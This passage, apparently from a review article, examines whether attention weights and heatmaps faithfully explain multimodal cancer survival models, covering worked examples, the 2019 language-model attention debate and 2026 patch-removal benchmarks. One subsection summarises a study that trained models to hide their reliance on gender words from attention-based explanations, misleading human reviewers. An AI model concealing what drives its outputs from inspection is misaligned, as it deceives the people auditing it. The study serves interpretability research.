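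A third option is to replace the patient's data for one modality with the average patient's. Suppose the average patient has projected values of −0.5 for the image, −1 for the report and 5 for the genes, and the weights stay the same. Replacing the kidney patient's image lowers her score by 0.40, replacing her genes lowers it by 0.09, and replacing her report does not change it.

| Modality | Weight | Projected value | Contribution | Effect by deletion | Effect compared with an average patient |
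|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.665 | 0.1 | +0.067 | −0.52 | +0.40 |
| Report | 0.245 | −1 | −0.245 | −0.44 | 0 |
| Genes | 0.090 | 6 | +0.540 | +0.56 | +0.09 |

The image is nearly irrelevant in the fourth column, strongly protective in the fifth and the main cause of her high risk in the last. All three figures are correct because they measure different things. An oncologist who wants to know why her risk is higher than other patients' needs the last column, and these numbers would justify going back to the slide. An oncologist who wants to know what the model would predict without a slide needs the fifth column. A statement that the image "drove" the prediction is therefore incomplete without the comparison it is based on.

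The same choice arises for single words or patches. LIME, a common explanation method, replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for long texts in their model, a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to its attention weight times its projected value, minus the same product for the placeholder. A word with a high attention weight can therefore have a LIME score near zero if the placeholder has a similar product.

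Lopardo and colleagues also derived how the output responds to a small change in one input. With one attention head and one number per modality, their result comes down to

$$\text{change in } r \approx a_i \times (\text{change in } u_i) + a_i\,(u_i - r) \times (\text{change in } s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the attention score before the softmax. The first term is the change in the modality's own value. The second is the weight it gains from the others or loses to them. If a differently worded report had an attention score of 2 instead of 1 and the same projected value, the kidney patient's risk would fall from 0.36 to −0.04. Part of the fall would come from the genes, whose contribution would drop from 0.54 to 0.38 without any change in her gene expression.

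### What larger models add

The simple model has one attention step, with nothing before it and only a linear layer after it. Published survival models are more complicated, and each added component is another reason a modality's weight can differ from its effect on the prediction.

Most models put further layers between the combined vector and the risk score. Fan and colleagues use a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose that in one patient the other modalities bring a unit's input to −0.5 and the genes add 0.3. The unit outputs zero with or without the genes. If the other modalities bring the input to 0.1 in a second patient, the same 0.3 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4. The genes could have the same vector and weight in both patients but affect only one prediction. PS3, by Raza and colleagues, also applies layer normalisation after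 attention, which rescales the entries of each vector to a standard average and spread. This makes the effect of one input depend on the size of all the others.

Skip connections are a second addition. They carry an input around the attention step and add it to the result, as in the formula that *GlobEnc* (2022), a paper on language models, gives for one attention layer:

$$z_i^{+} = \sum_j a_{ij}f(x_j) + x_i.$$

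Here $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector of input $j$, and the final $x_i$ has no attention weight. If a skip connection added the kidney patient's gene value of 6 to the attention result of 0.36, the output would be 6.36. The genes would contribute 6.54 and the other two modalities −0.18, but the genes' weight in the chart would still be 9%. In language models, the skip connection often contributes more than attention does. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that skip connections and layer normalisation largely cancel the mixing done by attention, so each word's vector still comes mostly from that word.

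Some multimodal models have a path from input to output that skips the attention network. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, built a small model that detects cognitive decline from heart, brain, movement and speech measurements. One path uses attention over the four modalities, and a parallel linear path connects every measurement directly to the output. In seven of their simulated scenarios, the attention path accounted for only 11–29% of the variation in the model's output, so even a perfect explanation of that path would have left most of the prediction unexplained.

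Earlier layers can also mix whole modalities, much as PS3 mixes the segments of a report. Suppose that a first attention layer makes the image vector 60% image and 40% genes and leaves the gene vector alone. A second layer then gives these vectors the same weights as before, 0.665 and 0.090. The chart would show a ratio of more than seven to one, but tracing the shares back to the original inputs gives nearly equal values, 0.399 for the image and 0.356 for the genes. In the prostate cancer model PROFUSEme, the weights in the last of the four attention layers would apply to vectors already mixed three times.

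Larger models also run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer, and each head has its own weights. Anyone who wants a single weight per modality must combine them. Lopardo and colleagues note that the two most common methods, taking the average or the maximum, can lead to very different explanations. Suppose that the first of three heads gives the genes 0.90 and the image and report 0.05 each, while the other two heads both give the image 0.55, the report 0.40 and the genes 0.05. The image then has the highest average weight (0.38, against 0.33 for the genes), but the genes have the highest maximum (0.90, against 0.55 for the image). Neither method accounts for how strongly the later layers use each head.

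*Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) describes a model that writes pathology reports. The "modality contribution" shown as a bar for each case is the average of the last layer's fusion weights over all the words of the generated report, all heads and all entries of the vectors within each head. A modality that determined only the tumour grade would have a short bar, because most of the words in the report concern other things.

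Attention weights also contain no information when there is only one input to weight. A softmax over a single input always returns 1, because it divides a number by itself. If a survival model condensed the slide into one vector and used cross-attention from the genes to that vector, the slide's weight would be 1 for every patient, including patients with a blank slide. Copying the vector does not make the weights informative. The model in *Token-Region Guided Cross-Attention Fusion for Multimodal Affect Interpretation* (2026) uses attention from words to parts of an image. When it has only one vector for the whole image, it repeats that vector to match the length of the text. The copies get identical scores, so the attention is split evenly whatever the image shows.

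### How the number of tokens changes a modality's total

The summed attention on a modality depends on how many tokens it has, where tokens are the separate vectors that enter the attention step. PS3 has 50 tokens for the gene-expression pathways and 16 for the slide. If every token gets the same weight, the pathways get 50/66, or 76%, of the weight on these two modalities. A reader of the chart would conclude that the model relies mainly on gene expression, although it weights all tokens equally.

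For the slide to reach half of the total, its average token would need about three times the weight of the average pathway. Each modality's share under uniform attention also depends on how many tokens the design gives it. Uniform attention would give the genes 98% if the 662 pathways of ProtoPathway replaced the 50, and would give the slide 99.5% if 10,000 unclustered patches were used with 50 pathways. *RollingQ* (2025), a study of multimodal transformers, likewise treats a modality's attention score as a sum over its tokens.

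PS3's prototypes greatly reduce the imbalance, from 50 pathway tokens against 10,000 slide tokens to 50 against 16, but each modality's summed weight still needs to be compared with its uniform share. In PS3, a slide total of 40% would be well above its uniform share of 24%, and a pathway total of 60% would be well below its share of 76%. Dividing each total by its uniform share corrects for the number of tokens, but not for the size or sign of the projected values.

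The number of pathway vectors does affect the calculation. Under uniform attention, 76% of the mixture comes from them. But that percentage follows from how the researchers grouped the genes and is the same for every patient, so it can't explain why one patient's risk is higher than another's.

### When trained attention is just an average

Training does not always remove uniform attention. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, found it in a trained model that was more accurate than any published model they compared it with. The model estimates the severity of depression from the transcript, audio and video of interviews. Each modality assigns cross-attention weights to the utterances of each of the other two, which makes six cross-attention modules. The researchers trained the model from five random starting points and measured how evenly each module spread its weights. All six modules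 scored 1.000 in every run, on a scale where 1 means perfectly uniform.

The attention weights were nearly equal because the layers before cross-attention produced small outputs and nothing in the network enlarged the scores. A softmax turns scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, for example, into weights of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Each module therefore computed almost a plain average over the utterances. When the researchers replaced cross-attention with attention inside each modality, the agreement between predicted and true severity fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

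The modalities had very different effects on the predictions. Tang and colleagues gave each of the 56 test participants another participant's data for one modality at a time and counted how many predicted totals changed. Swapping the transcript changed 81–82% of them, the video 5% and the audio none. But adding up the cross-attention weights on each modality would give each one exactly a third of the total, because each modality receives attention in two of the six modules and the weights in a module sum to 1 for each utterance that assigns them.

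The model analyzed interviews, and its audio and video features predicted almost nothing on their own, so the result does not show how often this happens in cancer models. But it does show that a successful multimodal model can have attention weights that favor no modality. Tang and colleagues' measure of evenness takes almost no computation, so anyone who publishes attention weights could report it.

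Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in weights over whole modalities. With four modalities, an even split is 0.25 each, and the average weights stayed between 0.249 and 0.251 in all seven scenarios mentioned earlier. Speech got about a quarter of the attention even in a scenario where the speech data were pure noise. The researchers then set each modality to its average in the training data and measured the loss in AUC, the counterpart of the C-index for yes-or-no outcomes. The change ranged from practically nothing to a loss of 0.041, depending on the modality and the scenario. The rank correlation between weight and loss ranged from −0.32 to +0.32 across scenarios.

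Some of that mismatch may come from the measured losses that the weights were compared with, which agreed only moderately with the true quality of the simulated signals (an average rank correlation of 0.37). But weights this close to equal could not have ranked the modalities reliably, whatever they were compared with. Changing the training so that the weights varied more between people did not improve accuracy, and in the worst case the AUC fell from 0.874 to 0.769.

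### When a weight does track the effect

Attention weights approximate each modality's contribution if the model has one attention layer, no path that bypasses it and a linear output, and if the projected values have the same sign and similar sizes. For example, if the kidney patient's projected values were 1.8 for the image, 2.0 for the report and 2.2 for the genes, their shares of the risk score would be 63.5%, 26.0% and 10.5%, close to the chart's weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

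In the one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analyzed, an input's average attention weight correlates with some measures of how sensitive the output is to that input. This is because the weight multiplies both terms of the formula for how a small change in the input changes the output. They warn that the correlation may not hold for deeper models, and even in their model, an input with a positive weight can have a negative effect on the output.

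The conditions apply to contributions, which compare a modality with zero, so even when they hold, the weights don't reliably show how the risk score would change if a modality were missing. With values of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, deleting the image would raise the score slightly, even though the image has the largest weight and the largest contribution. If all three values were identical, deleting any one modality would leave the score unchanged, whatever its weight.

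Few of the published survival models come close to meeting these conditions. PS3 has other networks between attention and its linear output. The scaling in Deng and colleagues' lung cancer model limits the differences in size, but negative coefficients in a later layer could still reverse the sign of a modality's effect. In discrete-time models, each modality also has a separate projected value for every interval, so the same modality could raise the hazard in the first year and lower it in the third.

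If a model has one attention layer and a linear output, checking the remaining condition takes one dot product per modality. Its developers could print the projected values next to the weights, or chart the contributions instead of the weights. The contributions would add up to the patient's risk score and show which modalities lowered it.

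## What did earlier experiments on attention in language models show?

Doubts about attention as an explanation come from a dispute among researchers in natural language processing. In 2019, four groups tested whether attention weights show which words determined a text model's prediction. Most of their models were classifiers with a single attention layer, which used nearly the same formula that Ilse and colleagues used for image patches. Before that layer, an encoder turned each word into a vector. Many of the encoders were recurrent and read the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contained information about the words around it.

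### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on texts including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries.

Earlier experiments compared attention weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. On long film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient was about 0.44, so they put roughly 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across all datasets, attention's average correlations in recurrent models ranged from −0.02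 to 0.49 with the gradient and from −0.01 to 0.47 with leave-one-out.

With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, attention's correlations with the gradient rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. Part of this rise comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradient. They held the attention weights fixed, so when the encoder doesn't mix information between words, each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But the correlation with leave-one-out, which they measured by rerunning the whole model without the word, also rose, by about 0.375 on average.

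In their better-known second experiment, Jain and Wallace used a model that had classified a film review as negative, with a lot of attention on the word "waste". They kept the word vectors and replaced only the attention weights. When they moved most of the attention to "was", the output was still 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

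They called such replacements adversarial attention and searched for them systematically. For each text, an optimizer looked for the weights $\tilde a$ that differed most from the original weights $a$ but changed the prediction $\hat y$ by at most 0.01:

$$\max_{\tilde a}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde a)-\hat y(a)|\le 0.01.$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to this maximum. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where changing the weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those summaries reveal the diagnosis.

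"Attention is not Explanation" concluded that an attention heatmap should not be presented as showing which words were responsible for a prediction. It also acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that the model itself might never produce the alternative attention weights the paper tested.

### Removing inputs until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, ignoring how the encoder had produced those vectors from the words. To remove an input, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the combined vector would shrink towards zero and be unlike any the model had processed in training.

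They first removed only the highest-weighted input and compared the effect with that of removing a random one. Removing the highest-weighted input usually had the larger effect. But in models that weight whole sentences, 84–90% of texts kept the same predicted class after either removal, probably in part because several sentences often support the same answer.

Serrano and Smith then removed inputs in descending order of attention until the predicted class changed. Suppose the class of a five-sentence review changes once the three highest-weighted sentences are gone, but removing only the third would have been enough. In that case, the first two were ranked too high. Finding the smallest set of inputs whose removal changes the class would mean trying every combination, which is impossible for a text of a hundred words, so they compared attention with other rankings. If another ranking changes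 the class with fewer removals, the set removed by attention was not the smallest. If none does, a smaller set could still exist.

When inputs were removed in ranked order until the model's predicted class changed, ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order but more than ranking by gradients. In all 16 models with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In some models, at least half of the texts kept their class until nearly every input was gone.

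The encoder mattered here too. In models without one, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith think that recurrent encoders spread the information in a few important words across many vectors, so that no single vector is essential. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

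### Could one trained model produce the alternative weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from adversarial attention. The film reviews averaged 179 words, and the prediction is a single number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights produce the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text and had disconnected the weights from the network that computes them, so they never showed that one trained model could produce all the alternatives.

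Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They retrained them with equal attention weights and compared F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. For one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task is of little use for testing attention as an explanation. For the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between these runs, so it is less impressive that a search can find very different weights.

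They then trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions while giving different attention weights. Its loss for each text was

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_a\,\|\,a_b),$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the adversary. The first term penalizes differences in prediction and the second rewards differences in attention, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. On four datasets, the adversary's F1 stayed within 0.01 of the original's while the average divergence between their weights reached 0.41–0.51. A trained model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights. How far this can go depends on the data. On long film reviews the divergence reached 0.62 with no loss of accuracy, but on the diabetes task a divergence of 0.65 reduced F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be manipulated,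 but that the search on one text at a time had greatly exaggerated how easily.

Their last test used the weights to guide a simpler model, which sees each word without its neighbours. They fixed this model's attention weights in advance and trained the rest of the model. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
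| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were better than equal weights on every task, and much better than the adversary's on all but anaemia. This suggests that the learned weights mark words that help with the task. But a word can be useful to a second model without having determined the first model's prediction, so this test provides only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

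### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them. They added a penalty of $-\lambda\log(1-m)$ to the training loss, where $m$ is the total attention on those words.

In one task, models used a short biography to classify someone as a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had reduced the number of female surgeons and male non-surgeons in the data, so that gender helped to predict the answer. A recurrent model reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words and 93.3% without them. After normal training, it gave these words 50.3% of its attention. When training penalized attention to these words, their share fell to 0.08%, but accuracy was still 96.4%. The method also worked on BERT, which has 12 attention layers,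 and to some extent on a translation model. It failed for the smaller models on one sentiment task, where accuracy fell along with the attention.

To find out how the models did this, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero in models that identify gender from pronouns. The recurrent model still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, because its encoder had already copied the information into neighbouring words' vectors. The accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50%. In that model, longer pronoun vectors had made up for the small weights, much as the kidney patient's genes had a large effect despite a weight of 9%.

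The researchers also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention and 0% when they came from manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. The students rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). The sample was tiny and the manipulation was deliberate, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training produces attention that hides a model's reliance on an input.

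### What each side meant by "explanation"

The dispute was milder than the papers' titles suggest. For Jain and Wallace, an explanation identifies the inputs responsible for the output, so two very different explanations of the same output cast doubt on each other. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of others doesn't make it false. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the stricter standard makes sense for anyone who wants the one faithful account of a model, and that their own adversarial models should make such a person hesitate to rely on attention.

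Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to unstated assumptions behind the tests. Jain and Wallace's search depends on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Removal tests depend on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. All three assumptions can fail in survival prediction. Two models could give every patient the same risk score even though one takes the tumour's grade from the pathology report and the other infers it from the slide. The report and the slide are also unlikely to contribute independently, because both contain information about the same tumour.

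### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers have not settled whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview, still calls the distinction between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation "an active research question". The most informative recent experiment suggests that the answer depends on the model, the task and the test.

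Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest, deleted the rest, and checked whether this preserved more of the prediction than keeping a random set of the same size. Attention did better than the random sets more than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while gradients did so in only 14. This weakens the case for judging attention by its agreement with gradients, as Jain and Wallace partly did.

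The result could also depend on how the researchers removed words. For one Llama model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat 86.4% of random sets when they deleted the other words, but only 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts. For a Qwen model on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. They also checked three models on this task and detected no correlation between an explanation's success in the test and its overlap with words that people had marked as important, which is direct evidence for treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties.

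Other results from 2026 are less favourable to attention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention on prepositions, articles and punctuation in language models by 16–24% and found little or no overall benefit. However, they had confirmed the increase only over short distances in the text. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on a number-theory problem, the input with the largest measured effect received less than 1% of the attention in the head examined.

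### What carries over to survival models

The findings about encoders probably apply best to survival models. Attention weights were better explanations in text models that kept the words separate until the weighting step. A survival model that encodes each patch separately and has one attention layer resembles those models. PROFUSEme has four joint attention layers, which makes it closer to the recurrent text models, so there is more reason to distrust its weights.

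The argument from alternative weights still applies to three modalities, but it is weaker than for 179 words. In the simple model of the kidney patient, weights of 0.007 for the image, 0.800 for the report and 0.193 for the genes would give the same risk score of 0.36 as the original 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. However, because the three weights must sum to 1, only two can vary freely. If the alternative weights also had to reproduce all four hazards of a discrete-time model, there would usually be no exact solution. Three modalities also have only eight combinations, so removal tests don't need to compare rankings.

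Counting removals until the decision changes doesn't transfer directly to survival models, because a risk score has no predicted class. Researchers could split patients into two groups at the median risk, but whether a patient changed group would then depend on how close their score was to the median, as well as how much it shifted. A better test would measure the change in the risk score itself and compare it with the change from removing something at random. A tolerance of 0.01 also has no fixed meaning on a risk scale, so the tolerance would have to be set relative to the spread of scores among patients.

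The lymphoma, lung cancer and glioblastoma studies described earlier also had few patients, between 187 and 386. The diabetes model's weights varied between training runs even though it was trained on 7,734 discharge summaries. The weights in the cancer studies are probably at least as unstable, though only repeated training can show whether they are. The equal-weights test is just as easy to apply to cancer models, and Fan and colleagues have already run a version of it.

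Pruthi and colleagues' result matters in medicine even when nobody is trying to hide what a model uses. For example, if earlier layers have mixed the modalities, a hospital can't use a low attention weight on the image to rule out that the model relies on slide staining.

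## Do attention heatmaps on tissue slides show what drives the predicted risk?

Attention heatmaps usually don't show what drives the predicted risk, at least in models that take only the slide as input. The best evidence is a March 2026 benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, which compared attention with five other ways of scoring a slide's patches. Attention often did no better than ordering the patches at random.

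That result is hard to reconcile with how papers on survival models describe their figures. For example, *ME-Mamba* (2025), which presents a multimodal model, describes the attention weights behind its heatmaps as scores based on each patch's "contribution to the final prediction". It supports this with visual evidence that the highest-scoring patches contain abnormal nuclei, and that the nuclei look worse in a patient with a survival time of 10 months than in one with 131 months.

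### The patch-removal test

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call their test "patch flipping". It requires a trained model and a heatmap with a score for every patch on a slide.

1. Sort the patches by score and divide them into 100 groups of equal size.
2. Remove the highest-scoring group, run the model on the remaining patches and record the output. Then remove the next group as well, and continue until no patches remain.
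3. Start again with the full slide and remove the groups in the opposite order, lowest scores first.
4. Average the outputs along each of the two curves and subtract one average from the other.

If $f(X_m)$ is the model's output after $m$ groups have gone, the formulas are

$$A = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m), \qquad \text{SRG} = A_{\text{lowest first}} - A_{\text{highest first}}.$$

In a survival model, the output is the risk score, and a high patch score should mean that the patch raises the risk. Removing the top patches first should therefore lower the risk quickly, while removing the bottom patches first should keep it high. A faithful heatmap thus has a large Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG). A random order has an SRG of zero on average, because its reverse is also a random order.

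Suppose a slide has three patches, and the model has one attention layer and a linear output. Patch A has an attention weight of 0.5 and would give a risk score of 1 if it were the only patch. Patch B has a weight of 0.3 and a score of −1, and patch C has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 4. The slide's risk score is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1. The table shows how this score changes under two heatmaps, one made from the attention weights and one from the patches' individual scores.

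| Patches removed | Attention, highest first | Attention, lowest first | Own score, highest first | Own score, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum divided by 3 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2.29 |

The SRG is −1.25 for attention and about 2.2 for the other heatmap. Patch A has half the attention, but removing it does not change the risk score. Patch C adds the most risk, although it has the least attention.

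The test needs no annotations from pathologists, so it also works for survival prediction, where patches have no correct labels. Slide models accept any number of patches, so the researcher can leave some out without replacing them, whereas removing a region from an ordinary photograph leaves a hole that the researcher has to fill.

### Three methods that beat attention

Single-patch prediction, which the benchmark calls "Single", runs the model on one patch at a time and uses the output as that patch's score. The second heatmap in the example works this way. In a one-layer linear model, this score is the patch's projected value and doesn't depend on the weight the patch had on the full slide. The method needs one run per patch, but each run is very small. It misses anything that depends on two patches together.

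Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the output among the units below in proportion to what they contributed. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and unit $i$ contributed $q_{ij}$ to it, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

which keeps the total the same from one layer to the next. In attention layers, LRP treats the weights as fixed numbers. For the one-layer linear model this gives each patch its weight times its projected value, the same quantity as the contributions in the kidney patient's example. Patches A, B and C would get 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. The signs separate tissue that raises the risk from tissue that lowers it, and a score near zero marks tissue that hardly matters.

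Integrated gradients, which Zhou and colleagues applied to genes, here starts with every patch vector at zero and scales all of them up to their real values. The score of patch $k$ adds up the output's responses along the way over the entries $d$ of its vector:

$$\text{IG}_k = \sum_d x_{kd}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha X)}{\partial x_{kd}}\,d\alpha.$$

It takes more computation than LRP but is easier to set up, because standard software includes it and it works on any network with gradients. The last two methods in the benchmark are related but simpler, using the gradient only at the real input. One multiplies the gradient by the input, and the other squares the gradient.

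### Results in 60 settings

The benchmark covers ten datasets. Four are for classification: finding tumour in lymph nodes, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, detecting human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck tumours, and predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer. Two are for regression, in which the model predicts a number such as a gene's activity. The other four are TCGA survival cohorts for breast, kidney, brain and colorectal cancer.

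Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained three types of model on every dataset, using patch vectors from each of two image encoders, for a total of 60 settings. The first type uses the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues. The second is a transformer, whose attention layers combine information across patches before the prediction. The third, Mamba, processes the patches as a sequence and then applies attention pooling.

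The researchers ranked the six methods and a random order by SRG on each test slide, from 1 (best) to 7. Single had a mean rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and the two simple gradient methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, so the researchers also compared the methods slide by slide. The gap between the top three and the rest was large by that measure too. The random order was in the same group as attention.

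This split appeared for both encoders and in the survival tasks taken separately. The best method depended most on the type of model. Single was best for attention pooling and Mamba, and LRP for transformers. LRP for slide models is the same group's earlier work, so its rank warrants some caution, but other researchers had proposed Single, which came first overall.

### A survival model for kidney cancer

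The paper examines one survival model in detail, a transformer that predicts overall survival in clear cell kidney cancer with a C-index of 0.70. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the most faithful heatmaps, with a mean rank of 1.4 against 2.3 for Single and integrated gradients. All three methods beat attention by a moderate to large margin, and on many slides the attention heatmap was no more faithful than a random one.

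A transformer has no single attention weight per patch, so the researchers had to build one. They used attention rollout, which averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the matrices of all layers together:

$$\tilde A = \prod_l \left(\tfrac12 A^l + \tfrac12 I\right).$$

The heatmap shows the row of $\tilde A$ for the token the model uses to make its prediction. Rollout leaves out the patch vectors and everything else the layers do, so it has most of the gaps described earlier for modality weights.

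One kidney cancer patient had a recorded time of about 21 months and a risk score of −0.63, which indicates a very poor prognosis on a scale from −4 to 0. LRP and Single marked similar areas of the slide as evidence of high risk, but the attention heatmap highlighted considerably different structures. An oncologist who had only the attention heatmap could easily re-examine the wrong part of the tumour.

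Even the better heatmaps show risk only relative to a particular baseline. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues define high and low risk relative to a hazard of 0.5 in every interval, which corresponds to a risk score of −0.94. Few clinicians would compare a patient with someone who has a 50% chance of dying in each interval rather than with the average patient.

### Where attention did better

Attention was more competitive in classification. Almost all the non-significant differences were between methods in the same group. The only exceptions were in lymph node tumour detection, where attention did not differ significantly from integrated gradients in the attention-pooling and Mamba models. Attention's lack of sign matters less in tumour detection because the evidence points mostly in one direction.

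Another experiment on the same lymph node data fits this. In *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026), removing the 10% of patches that a model scored highest reduced its AUC from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing the same number of random patches reduced it only to 0.961. Patch scores from a tumour detector can therefore be informative.

Simple architectures help as well. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) revealed patches to trained classifiers one at a time, in ranked order, and counted how many the model needed to give the correct class with 90% confidence. They also trained a separate selector to find shorter lists. For simple attention pooling, the selector could improve little on the model's own ranking, which was already close to the shortest list. For a transformer, the selector needed 32–56%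 fewer patches than a ranking taken from the model. All three datasets were for classification tasks.

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, found that attention identified the patches that models rely on better than random selection did, on average across nine model designs and nine datasets, five of them survival cohorts. Keeping only the patches with the most attention lowered the average performance score by 0.078, compared with 0.180 for keeping random patches. Removing the high-attention patches lowered it by 0.033, while removing random ones made practically no difference. The averages combine classification and survival, so they don't show how well attention did on survival alone. They also measure performance, not changes in individual patients' risk scores.

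So attention carries some information about which patches matter. It did worse when the benchmark tested the harder question of whether the patches with the most attention are the ones that raise the output.

### Is the removal test fair to attention?

The test favors Single. Near the end of each curve only a few patches remain, so the output is close to what those patches would give on their own, which is what Single measures. In a one-layer linear model, removing the patch with the highest Single score can never raise the risk, because the risk is a weighted average of the patches' individual scores. I would therefore not give much weight to Single's lead in attention-pooling models.

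This explains little of attention's poor result, though, since LRP and integrated gradients remove nothing and still beat it clearly.

It matters more that attention weights have no sign. A high-attention patch may lower the predicted risk, and removing it first would then raise the curve instead of lowering it. Attention could therefore pick out the most influential patches and still get an SRG near zero. The benchmark's other regression example, an attention-pooling model that predicts a DNA-repair score in breast cancer, shows something close to this. On the example slide, attention highlighted much the same structures as LRP and Single, but it could not separate evidence for a high score from evidence for a low one. Across the test set, many of its heatmaps did no better than random.

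Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much class-specific information improves a heatmap's score. They tested heatmaps for a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their deletion score is the area under the model's confidence curve as the top-ranked regions are removed, so lower is better. Attention from the last layer scored 0.407, and a random order scored 0.512. Grad-CAM, a gradient method that explains one chosen class, scored 0.336. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes to remove the class-specific information, its score worsened to 0.475, which is worse than attention's.

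The same cause probably explains some of attention's weaker performance in the slide benchmark. It can't explain all of it, because multiplying the gradient by the input gives signed scores, and that method was also in the lower group.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that results depend on how the researcher removes a region. When they painted regions black, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they blocked the regions inside the transformer's attention calculation, the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, well ahead of random. Blocking is more like leaving patches out of a slide, which supports the slide benchmark's design.

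Leaving patches out can still produce unusual inputs. The benchmark's models were trained on samples of 2,048 patches per slide. On a slide with 10,000 patches, roughly the last fifth of each curve comes from sets smaller than 2,048, and some of those sets may contain only fat or muscle. A survival model's behavior on a slide of pure fat is weak evidence of how it reached its prediction for the patient.

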